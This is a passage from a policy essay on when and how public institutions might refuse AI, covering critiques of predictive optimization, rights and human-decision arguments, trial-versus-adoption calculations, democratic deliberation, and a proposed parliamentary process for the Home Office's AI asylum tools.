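Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023), in *Against Predictive Optimization*, object to a narrower group of systems, in which machine learning predicts something about a person's future and an institution decides how to treat the person based on that prediction. One example is a model that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again. Amsterdam's fraud score arguably falls outside this group because it estimated whether something was wrong with an application already submitted.

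The researchers examined eight systems used in areas such as bail, hiring, lending and child protection, and looked for seven flaws in each. They found some evidence of every flaw in every system. For the life insurance system, all the evidence was partial or circumstantial, which they attribute to a lack of published information rather than to the system's merits.

One flaw is that a good prediction may not tell anyone what to do. A model may correctly predict that a student will drop out, but extra teaching will not help if the student is leaving because the family is moving to another city. The decision can also change the outcome. When a judge sets a higher bail because a model predicts reoffending, the higher bail can itself make reoffending more likely. An institution has to try different responses and compare the results to learn what helps, however accurate its predictions are.

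Another flaw is that if two groups reoffend at different rates, any imperfect model must do worse for one of them in some way. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 defendants in one group will reoffend, and 200 of 1,000 in another. In both groups, a model catches 80% of the reoffenders, and half of the people it flags do reoffend. It therefore wrongly flags 80 of the 900 people in the first group who would not have reoffended, or 9%, and 160 of the 800 in the second, or 20%. Developers can make these rates equal, but then the model will do worse for one group in some other way.

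Better AI might not bring predictions much closer to perfect. COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to predict reoffending, uses 137 facts about a defendant. Wang and colleagues cite a study in which people with little or no expertise in criminal justice predicted reoffending just as accurately, and a formula using only two facts did almost as well. Some crimes are committed on impulse, so no amount of data about a person would let anyone predict them.

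However, human decision-makers also predict. A judge who refuses bail is guessing what the defendant will do, often from the same arrest records, and faces the same mathematical limits. Wang and colleagues accept that human judgement is inconsistent, expensive and biased. They also accept that a predictive system might be legitimate if every alternative, including having no system, would either share its flaws or do serious harm.

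They therefore presume against such systems but don't object to them in principle. They want developers and deployers to answer 27 questions before using one, instead of leaving critics to prove harm afterwards. They would demand more of a court deciding whom to jail than of a travel agency predicting who wants a holiday. *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms* (Coston and Kawakami, 2022) likewise proposes questions about whether the predictive task itself is legitimate.

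The presumption is most convincing when an institution doesn't need to predict individuals' futures. For example, it could publish simple rules for who qualifies, or draw lots among qualified applicants for scarce university places. The presumption is less convincing when officials need a forecast anyway and the only question is who makes it.

### Accurate and still wrong

Some objections would remain even if the system never made a mistake. The union president Kenneth Blaylock, for example, complained that polygraphs intruded into people's thoughts. The objection to identifying people at a banned Pride march in Hungary is another example, because software that recognised every marcher would do more harm than software that missed most of them. This reason for refusing AI grows stronger as the technology gets better and cheaper, because a police force that could never have assigned officers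 to follow every protester can now identify them all.

But most rights have limits. European human rights law lets a government interfere with privacy if the interference has a legal basis and is necessary and proportionate to a legitimate aim. Accuracy then matters again, because a system that finds more missing children while stopping fewer passers-by is easier to justify. Rights can also conflict. One of the eight systems Wang and colleagues studied is Facebook's tool for predicting suicide. They note that predicting suicide on social media threatens privacy and civil liberties, but it may also save some of the people it identifies.

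It can therefore be hard to refuse an accurate system on these grounds unless its purpose is illegitimate, such as punishing peaceful protest, or it intrudes on far more people than the purpose can justify. Consent helps in some cases. Facebook could ask users whether they want their posts checked for signs of suicide, but police cannot ask everyone who walks down a street.

### Is a person owed a human decision?

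Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to significant decisions made solely by automated means. In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), the legal scholar Aziz Huq considered what might justify such a right. According to The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision*, Huq found every justification inadequate and suggested a right to a better decision instead, whether a human or a machine makes it. Adam-Prassl (2026), in *The Right to a Human Decision*, concludes that the European right has neither ensured accurate decisions nor protected dignity. He would prefer the law to strengthen people's own agency.

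People who review automated decisions can have little real control over them. Under a plan in Nevada, AI would draft rulings on unemployment benefit appeals from hearing transcripts and documents, and a human referee would review each draft and then sign or revise it. AUSPUBLAW's *Reason Giving Without Reasoners* (2025) reports that the plan aimed to cut the work from three hours to five minutes. A referee can hardly read a hearing transcript in five minutes, let alone find a reason to disagree with the draft. In Idaho, Raji and colleagues report, the officials who reviewed appeals said they had neither the authority nor the expertise to question a formula's results.

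These examples count against token human review, but not against the idea that people are owed a hearing. *A Relational Justification of AI Democratization* (Wielinga and Buijsman, 2024) cites research going back to the 1970s in which people were more satisfied with a decision, even an unfavourable one, when they thought the process was fair. They cared about being able to speak and about the decision-maker being willing to consider their needs.

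The same paper describes a 2019 experiment by Lee and colleagues with an algorithm that divided goods among a group. Participants thought the algorithm fairer when they could discuss and change the result, but not when they were given an explanation of how it worked. Even so, 80% of the groups changed nothing. They may have valued having a say, or they may have found that they could not improve on the result.

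If people mainly want to be heard by someone who can change the outcome, they could have that even when AI writes the first draft, provided the reviewer has enough time and authority. Solove and Matsumi (2023), in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, would go further, because they think decisions about people involve special emotional and moral considerations. Their point is strongest where the decision depends on mercy or on whether to believe someone, as in sentencing and asylum. In those cases, it is a good reason to keep AI from deciding, but not to stop a judge from using AI to find documents.

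Greater accuracy does not weaken this reason for refusing AI, because a more accurate machine still cannot be held accountable by the person it has judged. Changing attitudes might weaken it. The Regulatory Review's article suggests that people may eventually prefer government decisions made by AI.

### Harm that nobody can undo

An office that deports or jails someone because of a wrong score cannot give them the time back, however quickly it abandons the system. Institutions can also become unable to return to their old methods, for instance after dismissing the staff who knew how to do the work. Crootof (2019) warns in *“Cyborg Justice” and the Risk of Technological–Legal Lock-In* that using AI in the courts could make the law itself harder to change. These problems make the Collingridge dilemma worse, which is that a technology's effects are hard to predict early on, and the technology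 is hard to change by the time they are known.

A simple calculation shows how much the ability to stop is worth. Suppose an authority is considering using AI for ten years, with a 60% chance that it will do 10 units of good a year and a 40% chance that it will do 12 units of harm a year. Either a year of use or a year-long trial will reveal whether it does good or harm. Assume that the trial itself does no good or harm and that a gain in the tenth year counts as much as one in the first.

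| Choice | Calculation | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse for good | No gain or loss | 0 |
| Adopt now, with no way back | 10 × (0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 12) | 12 |
| Hold a year's trial, then adopt only if it goes well | 0.6 × 9 × 10 | 54 |
| Adopt now, and withdraw after a year if it does harm | (0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 12) + 0.6 × 9 × 10 | 55.2 |

The trial gives up one possibly good year to avoid the risk of ten bad ones. Adopting now with the option to withdraw is slightly better, because the first year is worth 1.2 on average. But the trial is better if withdrawing a harmful system loses more than 3 in value. It is also better if there is more than about a 3% chance that the authority will keep a harmful system for the other nine years because staff depend on it or nobody wants to admit a mistake. Given how reluctant the British government is to remove police cameras, 3% seems a low estimate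 for many public bodies.

The choice also depends on how likely the use is to do good. If that chance is below about 55%, the first year will do harm on average, so the trial is better even if withdrawal is free and certain. Adopting AI irreversibly is better than the trial only if the chance is above about 92%. The case for waiting weakens as AI improves and becomes more likely to do good, but an authority that relies more heavily on a better system may also find it harder to withdraw.

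A trial can also last too long. Each year of waiting loses 6 on average, so a trial of more than eight years would be worse than adopting AI immediately and irreversibly. If the harm takes longer than a year to appear, as a loss of professional skills might, a one-year trial may mislead everyone.

The calculation also adds gains and losses as though they fell on the same people. If a use of AI benefits taxpayers and harms claimants, a positive total does not make it fair to the claimants. An objection based on rights does not fit into the table.

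### The cost of refusing

In this example, an authority that permanently refuses AI gives up an expected benefit of 54 compared with one that holds a trial. The people who miss that benefit, such as patients whose doctors find their cancer late, usually never learn that AI might have helped them, so they are much less likely to organise than people a system has wrongly accused.

The procedure that AI would replace may also be worse. Suppose that without the score, the welfare office's caseworkers catch 60% of the fraud and wrongly flag 8% of honest claimants. They will flag 600 people correctly and 7,920 wrongly, so only 7% of their flags will be right. If the office refuses the score because 85% of the score's flags are wrong, it will miss 300 more cases of fraud and put 2,970 more honest people under suspicion.

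Those figures are invented, but there is evidence that people often predict badly. In 2006 Stefanía Ægisdóttir and colleagues reviewed 56 years of research comparing mental health professionals' judgement with statistical formulas and found the formulas somewhat more accurate on average. In a 2018 study of bail in New York City, Jon Kleinberg and colleagues estimated that judges guided by an algorithm could have jailed about 40% fewer defendants without an increase in missed court dates. The estimate came from a simulation, and real judges might not have followed the algorithm's advice.

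Solove and Matsumi argue that even if humans decide badly, machines won't necessarily do better. One reason for caution is that caseworkers make different mistakes, so someone misjudged by one may do better with another. If every office uses the same system, a person it misjudges will face the same mistake at all of them. Comparing humans only with machines can also leave out a third option that is better than either. For example, Wang and colleagues suggest helping defendants get to court instead of jailing those who a judge or a model predicts won't appear.

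Comparing AI with human decision-makers is a strong reply to people who refuse AI because of its errors, as long as someone has measured the errors on both sides. It is a weaker reply to people who object to what the AI is used for. For example, if an office should not treat every claimant as a suspect, that objection still applies even if its caseworkers already do so less accurately than the AI would.

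### Who has standing to refuse?

A good reason to refuse AI does not settle who may act on it. Many writers want the people affected by AI to take part in decisions about it. Himmelreich (2022), in *Against “Democratizing AI”*, opposes broadening and deepening public participation in this way, arguing that the call for it rests on weak grounds and that such participation duplicates existing institutions, uses up scarce resources, creates moral blind spots of its own, and is the wrong response to the injustices that prompted the call.

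Himmelreich's first objection is the strongest. Maas and Moreno Inglés (2024) explain in *Beyond Participatory AI* that Himmelreich thinks participation needs a justification because it is expensive and slow and may lead to worse decisions. Coercion, a pervasive impact on people's lives, or their involvement in a shared system of cooperation could justify it. But Himmelreich argues that AI adds none of these. A court coerces people whether or not it uses AI, and citizens already control courts through law and elections. The objection about resources is also serious, because the people with the most at stake often have the least time and money to take part. Wielinga and Buijsman agree that this is a problem and suggest paying participants and finding other ways to represent people who are too ill to attend.

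Maas and Moreno Inglés reply that AI does coerce people in a broader sense, because nobody can now live normally without being subject to it. This stretches the word a good deal, since one could say the same of electricity. Wielinga and Buijsman have a better reply, which applies Himmelreich's own test. They point out that civil servants in Dutch municipalities often develop systems for detecting fraud or checking benefit claims without any decision by elected politicians. A welfare office is coercive, and if no voter or councillor has approved how it now selects people for investigation, the existing institutions have not provided the control that Himmelreich relies on. Amsterdam's council, for example, learned of Smart Check in the month the pilot was due to start.

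Noorman and Swierstra's *Democratizing AI from a Sociotechnical Perspective* (2023) argues that leaving AI to existing institutions is too limited, because AI also influences how democracy itself works. *Don't Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons*, by Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues (2025), accepts that democratising AI may have drawbacks but argues that eight common objections to it are misconceptions.

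The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Himmelreich wants to make the administrative and executive parts of government more democratic, and requiring the council to vote before officials develop a fraud score would do that. Maas and Moreno Inglés want representatives of the affected groups to have real power, including the power to refuse a system before anyone builds it, but they do not want everyone involved in everything.

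They still disagree about whether the affected people should be able to overrule an elected body. Wielinga and Buijsman think a system ordered by an elected government does not dominate its citizens but can still oppress a group whose views the government never seriously considered. That is a strong argument for making the council hear benefit recipients and answer their objections before it votes, but a weaker one for giving them a veto, because other residents also have a legitimate interest in how the city spends its welfare budget. But if the objection is that scoring violates a right, a court should be able to stop the system even if most residents want it.

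## Could these processes govern decisions on AI?

Anyone with standing to refuse AI also needs a way to decide. Governments have used four procedures for other technologies: an assessment office that informs legislators, a moratorium, case-by-case approval by experts, and a citizens' panel. They mostly used them for technologies that had few uses and changed slowly, such as the polygraph or a genetic test.

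AI is harder to govern for five reasons. One model can serve many fields. Developers replace their models every few months, and people use them without asking permission. A few companies control the most capable models, and rivals abroad may carry on when one country holds back. *Democratic AI is Possible. The Democracy Levels* (2024) gives a similar list and adds that developers can exploit differences between countries' rules.

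| | Assessment office | Moratorium | Case-by-case approval | Citizens' panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model serves many fields | Can compare fields, but most need their own study | Can halt one use and leave the rest alone | Needs an application for each use | Can judge a few uses well, but not hundreds |
| Models change every few months | Findings on performance soon go out of date | Tests during the halt may cover an old model | Each update may need a new approval | Views on values last longer than views on accuracy |
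| People use AI without permission | Can measure such use | Binds institutions more than individuals | Covers only those who apply | Cannot stop anyone |
| A few companies control AI | Depends on them for access | Has few suppliers to police, but they can lobby | Can demand evidence before allowing a product | Loses credibility if a company runs it |
| Rivals abroad may not hold back | Can estimate what a refusal would cost | Hard to keep up if rivals gain an advantage | Works within one country | Cannot bind other countries |

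### Use without permission

All four processes work by influencing institutions, so they can do little about a person who asks a chatbot for advice at home. A decision not to use AI is more effective where an institution controls the final act. A British asylum decision counts only when the Home Office issues it, so a rule that AI may not refuse claims would cover every claim. Nobody has to approve a chatbot's advice, which is why Illinois's ban on AI therapy barely affected general chatbots. These processes are therefore better suited to asylum, sentencing and welfare benefits than to therapy or schoolwork.

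Even in asylum cases, an official could paste an interview into a chatbot on a private phone and copy out the answer. Managers can monitor office computers, but they can't easily tell whether a chatbot wrote a paragraph. They could offer staff an approved tool instead, though that means allowing part of what they wanted to refuse. Requiring officials to defend their reasons in person at appeals might help more, since someone who hasn't read the file will find that difficult.

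### Slow processes and fast models

The table shows roughly how many times developers would have replaced a leading model during some of the older processes and two recent ones, assuming one replacement every four months.

| Process | Time taken | Models replaced |
|---|---|---|
| Irish jury on AI in health care, first session to report | 5 months | 1 |
| Cambridge review of DNA research, halt to city ordinance | 7 months | 2 |
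| Polygraph study, request to findings | Under 9 months | 2 |
| A long report by the Office of Technology Assessment | 18 months or more | 4 or more |
| Mitochondrial donation, first scientific review to first patients | 7 years | 21 |
| AI in breast screening, first refusal to main trial results | 8 years | 24 |

The faster processes dealt with a narrow question, and in Cambridge and the polygraph case a legislature was waiting for the answer. Much of the delay in medicine comes from waiting for outcomes. Researchers can't count the cancers that appear between two screenings until that interval has passed, however quickly the committee meets.

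The comparison also exaggerates the problem, because deployers don't switch models every time a developer releases one. OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024. In April 2026, the Home Office gave all its asylum caseworkers a tool that runs on it. An assessment office could have written a full report on the model in the meantime. But a deployer can't count on keeping a model for long, because its developer may withdraw it.

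Supporters of citizens' assemblies reply that some delay is useful. DemocracyNext, an organisation that promotes assemblies, suggests that deliberation may slow things down "just enough" to reach decisions that are legitimate and take account of safety. The delay helps only if somebody has halted use of the technology in the meantime, as Congress did with the polygraph.

### Deciding on a use instead of a model

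Legislators can avoid much of the timing problem by ruling on a use of AI rather than a particular model. Whether AI may refuse an asylum claim is the same question whichever model the Home Office buys. A ban based on principle would therefore not need revisiting when the model changed, though one based on errors in interview summaries might need review within months.

This suggests splitting the decision, as Britain did with mitochondrial donation. Parliament would decide whether to permit the use, and a technical body would test each version of the system against a published standard. Testing a new version on past cases might take weeks, but changing a law usually takes much longer.

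The split does not fully solve the problem, because one use can gradually turn into another. A tool that summarises an interview may later point out inconsistencies in it, then recommend an outcome, then draft the refusal letter. A supplier could add each function in an ordinary software update, and officials might never notice that they had gone beyond what Parliament allowed.

There are also too many uses of AI for anyone to deliberate on them all. American federal agencies labelled 445 of their AI systems high-impact in 2025, and a panel that spent four days on each would sit every day for almost five years. Panels and legislatures therefore have to choose which uses to consider. The Ethics Advice Mechanism's *The next phase of artificial intelligence*, a November 2026 statement by the European Commission's scientific and ethics advisers, offers a reasonable starting point. It proposes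 letting lower-risk applications move faster and requiring stronger testing and human oversight for those that are high-risk, highly autonomous or hard to reverse.

### Companies that hold the evidence

Only a few developers make the leading AI models, so a regulator can more easily enforce a decision to keep those models out of a field. Models that anyone can download weaken this advantage.

The same concentration makes it harder to learn whether a system works, because the companies have most of the data and much of the expertise. The European advisers want Europe to be able to evaluate AI without relying on the companies that develop it. Landemore and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's cyber ambassador, see a similar weakness in the outside evaluators Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to admit. The companies would hire these evaluators and set the risk thresholds, so rivals have little reason to trust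 the results. Asylum seekers would have just as little reason to trust an evaluator chosen by the supplier of an AI system used in asylum cases.

Companies have also run their own public consultations. According to DemocracyNext's *Public deliberation can’t be an afterthought in AI governance*, Claudia Chwalisz told a conference in Brussels that these are promising, but that the companies still set the agenda and do not have to follow the results. Some also left out people who knew little about AI. Chwalisz thinks the decision to use predictive policing, or facial recognition in schools, should be made democratically and not by engineers, and that local governments are often better placed than global bodies to make it. Her case for local governments is convincing for a city's police or schools, but not for asylum, because a national ministry decides the claims.

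### Rivals abroad

How much foreign competition matters depends on the field. If France let AI decide asylum claims and Britain refused, Britain might have higher costs but would be no less secure. But an army that gives up autonomous weapons while its enemy keeps them may lose a war.

Landemore and Tang's essay is about the pace of AI development, but part of their reasoning applies to decisions not to use AI in a field. They compare AI development to a stag hunt. The hunters can catch a stag only if all of them stay at their posts, but any of them can leave to catch a hare. They would all prefer a share of the stag, and they go after a hare only because they fear someone else will.

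Suppose a government values refusing a technology together with its rival at 4, using it at 3 whatever its rival does, and refusing alone at 0. It should refuse only if it is more than 75% confident that its rival will refuse too, since 0.75 × 4 = 3. If refusing alone is worth 2.5 instead, it needs to be only about 33% confident. In asylum, refusing alone is probably worth almost as much as refusing together, so a government that dislikes using AI there hardly needs to consider what its rivals will do.

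Landemore and Tang conclude that governments need ways to verify what others are doing and a witness everyone believes, but not a world authority to command them. Such measures can help only governments that already prefer joint restraint. If Russia wants autonomous weapons whatever other countries do, inspections won't persuade it to give them up.

### Proposals for deliberating about AI

*Deciding How to Respond* (Fourie, 2025) sets out a procedure for policymakers responding to an AI system. Policymakers and representatives of the other groups involved first set the rules, including the scope, who takes part, and what happens if the participants don't agree. A wider group then considers whether the system expands or restricts what people can do in areas such as health, education and work. This group includes affected people, independent experts, developers, and interpreters who explain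 technical points and help affected people make themselves understood. Finally, the people who set the rules apply them, reach a decision, and publish their reasons and any remaining disagreements.

Agreeing in advance on what to do if there is no consensus would have helped the Royal Society when its forum on genetic testing split 50:50. The written record of arguments would also let outsiders check whether the decision-makers had ignored someone. But Fourie includes developers among the people who set the rules and reach the decision. Even though policymakers have the final say, a company should not help write the rules for judging its own product. Affected people would be recruited through an open invitation, which is a poor way to reach people who fear the authority that issues it. Fourie starts from the possible benefits of a system and wants policymakers to consider risk assessments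 separately. He expects the procedure to take a considerable but not prohibitive amount of time.

*The urban right to AI* (Mushkani, 2026), a doctoral thesis based on research in Montréal, deals more directly with AI systems whose use expands. Under one of its proposed rules, a city would need fresh authorisation to apply a system to new decisions, groups of people or objectives. A committee of the city council would authorise high-impact systems and major changes in scope. Standing groups of 12 to 18 residents, selected to reflect the population, would meet every quarter and could recommend a pause. Complaints, changes in the data or persistent disagreement would trigger a review. Every contract would allow the city to suspend the system and would specify when its use must end.

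This would have given Amsterdam's council a vote before officials tried Smart Check on real applicants. The proposal also uses cities' existing power to refuse contracts without these terms. Mushkani acknowledges that nobody has tested the arrangement through a full cycle of buying, using, updating and retiring a system. Mushkani also warns that organised interests could capture the residents' groups, members could tire, and officials could complete every document without changing anything. The thesis is about planning and public space, and Mushkani says that systems close to law enforcement would need special authorisation and perhaps a moratorium or ban.

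Citizens' Track on AI campaigns to make community assemblies and global deliberation part of international AI governance. Its supporters include the Ada Lovelace Institute. In July 2026 the campaign published recommendations for the next Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a United Nations process, and in September it held workshops to design a toolkit for community assemblies. A toolkit could help a town run a good assembly, but someone with authority must still agree beforehand to respond to the result.

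Landemore's *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* proposes working at three speeds. Within months, AI companies would use their chatbots to ask people around the world what they want from AI and what it should never be allowed to do. Online discussions between people would then test and correct the first results. Local and national assemblies would follow, and a global assembly could amend or replace the earlier conclusions. The final text would influence governments without binding them, much as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights does.

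The plan accounts for the speed of AI, and its question about what AI should never do invites people to reject some uses outright, which few panels have done. But a company would be using its own product to collect and summarise opinions about limits on that product. Landemore concedes that the first stage would have limited legitimacy, that models' outputs can reflect more extreme values than the public's, and that the companies would control how answers became a text. The later stages are meant to correct these problems, provided governments pay for them and commit to acting on the results. Weinberg (2026), of Carnegie California, argues that democratic institutions currently lack the capacity to govern deliberation that uses AI.

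### Faith in technical fixes

Oleart and Palomo Hernández (2025) make a more fundamental criticism in *Why AI Technosolutionism Harms Democracy and Deliberation*. They think supporters of citizens' panels treat political problems as technical ones, such as how to include more people or speed up translation, and then look to AI for the solution. In their view, panels fail because they bring people together as isolated individuals, away from the parties, unions and movements that could force a government to act.

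Oleart and Palomo Hernández observed a European Union panel on virtual worlds in 2023. The organisers introduced members to an artist who appeared as an avatar, and gave them virtual reality goggles for an online session. In the researchers' view, the equipment added nothing to the discussion and made it harder for people less used to technology to take part. The panel's recommendations were friendly to business. Oleart and Palomo Hernández also criticise the Habermas Machine, an experimental Google DeepMind system that writes statements for a group to rate and revises them to win more agreement. In DeepMind's experiments, groups agreed with its statements more than with statements by human mediators, but the members did not argue with one another.

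They warn that companies can use such exercises to "citizenwash" their pursuit of profit, while nobody questions why so few companies own AI. The warning applies well to a consultation that companies run through their own chatbots. It has less force against a panel that advises a legislature just before a vote, because parties and campaigners can use the panel's findings in the debate.

The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics* likewise calls for more attention to lasting democratic publics than to panels chosen by lot. Austria's experience gives this some support, since its mass movement against nuclear power achieved far more than its panel on genetic data. *The Algorithmic Hand* (2025) adds that most experiments in deliberation have stayed small and have rarely made institutions more responsive. But mass politics can overlook people with little political power.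 Asylum seekers cannot vote in British general elections unless they are also citizens of Ireland or a Commonwealth country, and voters may be hostile to them. A panel that has to hear refugees could raise interests that parties have little reason to defend.

### What to ask of an assembly

The case for assemblies is stronger if nobody expects them to do everything. Ordinary citizens are well placed to say what a society values and how much risk it should accept. They can also judge afterwards whether officials kept within those limits. Neither task requires them to diagnose a system failure within hours.

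Experts should diagnose technical failures, because the work requires speed and specialised knowledge and may involve information that would help attackers if it became public. In an emergency, officials may also have to suspend a system before an assembly can meet. The assembly can help by agreeing in advance what officials may do in such cases and by reviewing their conduct later.

Diagnosis still involves some value judgements. Engineers can find that a summary left out a claimant's account of being detained, but whether that counts as a serious error depends on what the claimant stands to lose. An assembly could define serious errors beforehand, and experts could then count them.

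### May AI decide asylum claims?

The British asylum system shows how the older processes might work together. The Home Office already uses two AI tools in asylum casework. One summarises interview transcripts, and the other answers caseworkers' questions about conditions and policy in claimants' countries. A spokesperson said that trained caseworkers make the decisions and the tools only help them find their way through records and policy, according to Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026).

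Open Rights Group's *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions* reports that 9% of summaries in the summary tool's pilot were inaccurate or incomplete and had to be left out. The group campaigns for a ban on AI in immigration decisions, but its figures come largely from official documents and ministers' answers. After the rollout, Home Office specialists checked 203 of about 70,000 summaries produced between April and July 2026. Electronic Immigration Network's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools* reports that 22% failed the first check, and that 30 of the 56 summaries in a second check also failed, which is 15% of the 203.

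Open Rights Group complains that the Home Office checked only 0.3% of the summaries. A random sample of 203 is enough to estimate the failure rate to within about six percentage points, so sample size is not the main problem. But if the sample was representative, between 10,000 and 15,500 summaries were faulty, and the Home Office cannot tell from the check which ones. It is also unclear what counted as a failure, and none of these figures compares the tool's summaries with caseworkers' own.

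The Home Office should not frame the question alone, because it wants faster decisions and has already adopted the AI tools. A parliamentary committee could consult refugees, caseworkers and the Home Office, then ask: "Should the Home Office use AI in deciding asylum claims and, if so, for which tasks and under what conditions?" Like the question for the Scottish jury on newborn blood samples, this one can be answered with a no.

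The committee should list the tasks separately: searching policy, summarising interviews, recommending an outcome, granting claims without a human decision, and refusing them without one. Grants and refusals differ because their errors harm different parties. Britain may return a wrongly refused applicant to persecution, whereas a mistaken grant mainly burdens the state.

It also has to define "deciding". *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews* (Illingworth, 2026) points out that claimants may correct the record of their interview but cannot see the summary that the decision-maker reads. If the summary omits a crucial fact, the tool may in effect have decided the claim. Researchers could test this by planting errors in the summaries of closed cases and asking caseworkers to decide those cases again. If caseworkers missed most of the errors, Parliament should treat summarising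 as part of deciding.

The committee would commission independent researchers to gather the evidence, as Congress had its assessment office do for the polygraph. They would compare AI summaries with caseworkers' summaries of the same interviews, in each of the main languages. To estimate a failure rate of about 15% to within one percentage point, they would need to check roughly 4,900 summaries.

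They could not easily measure whether the final decisions were right. A cancer missed by screening usually becomes apparent eventually, but officials seldom learn what happened to a person they sent home. Successful appeals are a partial guide, though they reveal few claims that were wrongly granted and depend on whether claimants have a good lawyer.

The researchers would also need a legal right to the prompts, logs and test results. According to Open Rights Group's *New report*, the Home Office has refused to release the prompts, and officials routinely cite national security when refusing requests about AI in the immigration system. Parliament could allow the Home Office to use the tools only if the researchers have access, so that withholding evidence would delay the Home Office rather than its critics.

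A citizens' jury of about 24 people, chosen by lot, would deliberate on questions that the AI's accuracy cannot settle, such as whether a person fleeing persecution is owed a human decision. A separate panel of people who have been through the asylum system would review the briefing materials and choose some of the witnesses. People whose cases are still open may be afraid to criticise the Home Office, so most panel members should already have secure status. The jury would vote on each task separately, report the numbers for and against, and say whether the Home Office may use AI before it has met any conditions. Ministers would have to respond to the jury's report before Parliament voted.

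Parliament would then decide, ideally by a free vote like the one on mitochondrial donation. If MPs allowed a task, an inspector would test each new version of the system before caseworkers could use it. The Independent Chief Inspector of Borders and Immigration can examine the current tools but only report on them, so requiring these tests before use would need a new power.

The process might take about 18 months from framing to vote, judging by the polygraph study and the Irish jury. By then developers would have replaced their leading models four or five times. The researchers would have to repeat their tests on the version the Home Office wanted to use, but the jury would not need to discuss again whether claimants are owed a human decision.

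**What "not yet" would require.** If Parliament refuses for now to let AI make decisions but is willing to reconsider its use for summaries, it should name the findings it wants, the body that must report them and the date they are due. For example, it could require that AI summaries omit important facts no more often than caseworkers' summaries do, that caseworkers catch most planted errors, and that claimants see and correct the summary before anyone relies on it. If the report came late, the halt would continue. Once it arrived, Parliament would have to vote within three months, so that ministers could not keep extending the halt indefinitely, as they did with genetic tests in insurance.

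Halting automated decisions would be easy because nobody makes them yet, but halting summaries would take a tool away from every caseworker. Open Rights Group wants the Home Office to suspend both tools, and ministers would probably reply that claimants would then wait longer. The figures published so far give that reply little support. Monthly decisions since April 2026 are down about 42% on the same period in 2025, and the average wait between interview and decision has risen by 29%. Staffing or changes in the law may explain this, so the figures do not show that AI slowed the work. A reasonable compromise would be to allow summaries only within the trial, where researchers check them and claimants can correct them.

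**Reopening the decision.** If AI had failed a test, the Home Office could apply again with a version that passed. If MPs had refused on principle, only a new vote could change the rule. A review every five years, like the one in Australia's genetic testing law, would give MPs a regular chance to reconsider. If Parliament had allowed the use of AI, a rise in serious errors or any new function would send the decision back to the committee, as Mushkani proposes for cities.

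| Step | Precedent | What is untried | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Committee frames the question | Scottish jury's two-part question | Giving refugees a say in the wording | The Home Office calls deciding "assisting" |
| Researchers gather evidence | Polygraph study, breast screening trial | A legal right to a ministry's AI records | Officials cite national security, or the supplier cites trade secrets |
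| Jury and refugee panel deliberate | Scottish jury with a patients' panel | Tying task-by-task votes on AI to a vote in Parliament | Organisers pick one-sided witnesses, or ministers ignore the report |
| Parliament votes | Mitochondrial donation | A free vote on a ministry's own use of AI | The government orders its MPs to vote yes |
| Inspector tests each version | Licences for fertility clinics | Testing every update before use | Too few staff, or tests that become a formality |
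| Committee reopens the matter | Australia's five-yearly review | Fresh permission for any wider use | An update adds a function that nobody reports |

A government with a secure majority could ignore most of this, and the people with the most at stake have little political influence. Putting the steps into law would give those people some protection, as long as claimants could enforce the steps in court, which the American rules for federal agencies don't allow. If claimants could appeal when the Home Office used an untested version or hid a summary, their lawyers would have a strong reason to check whether it had followed the rules.
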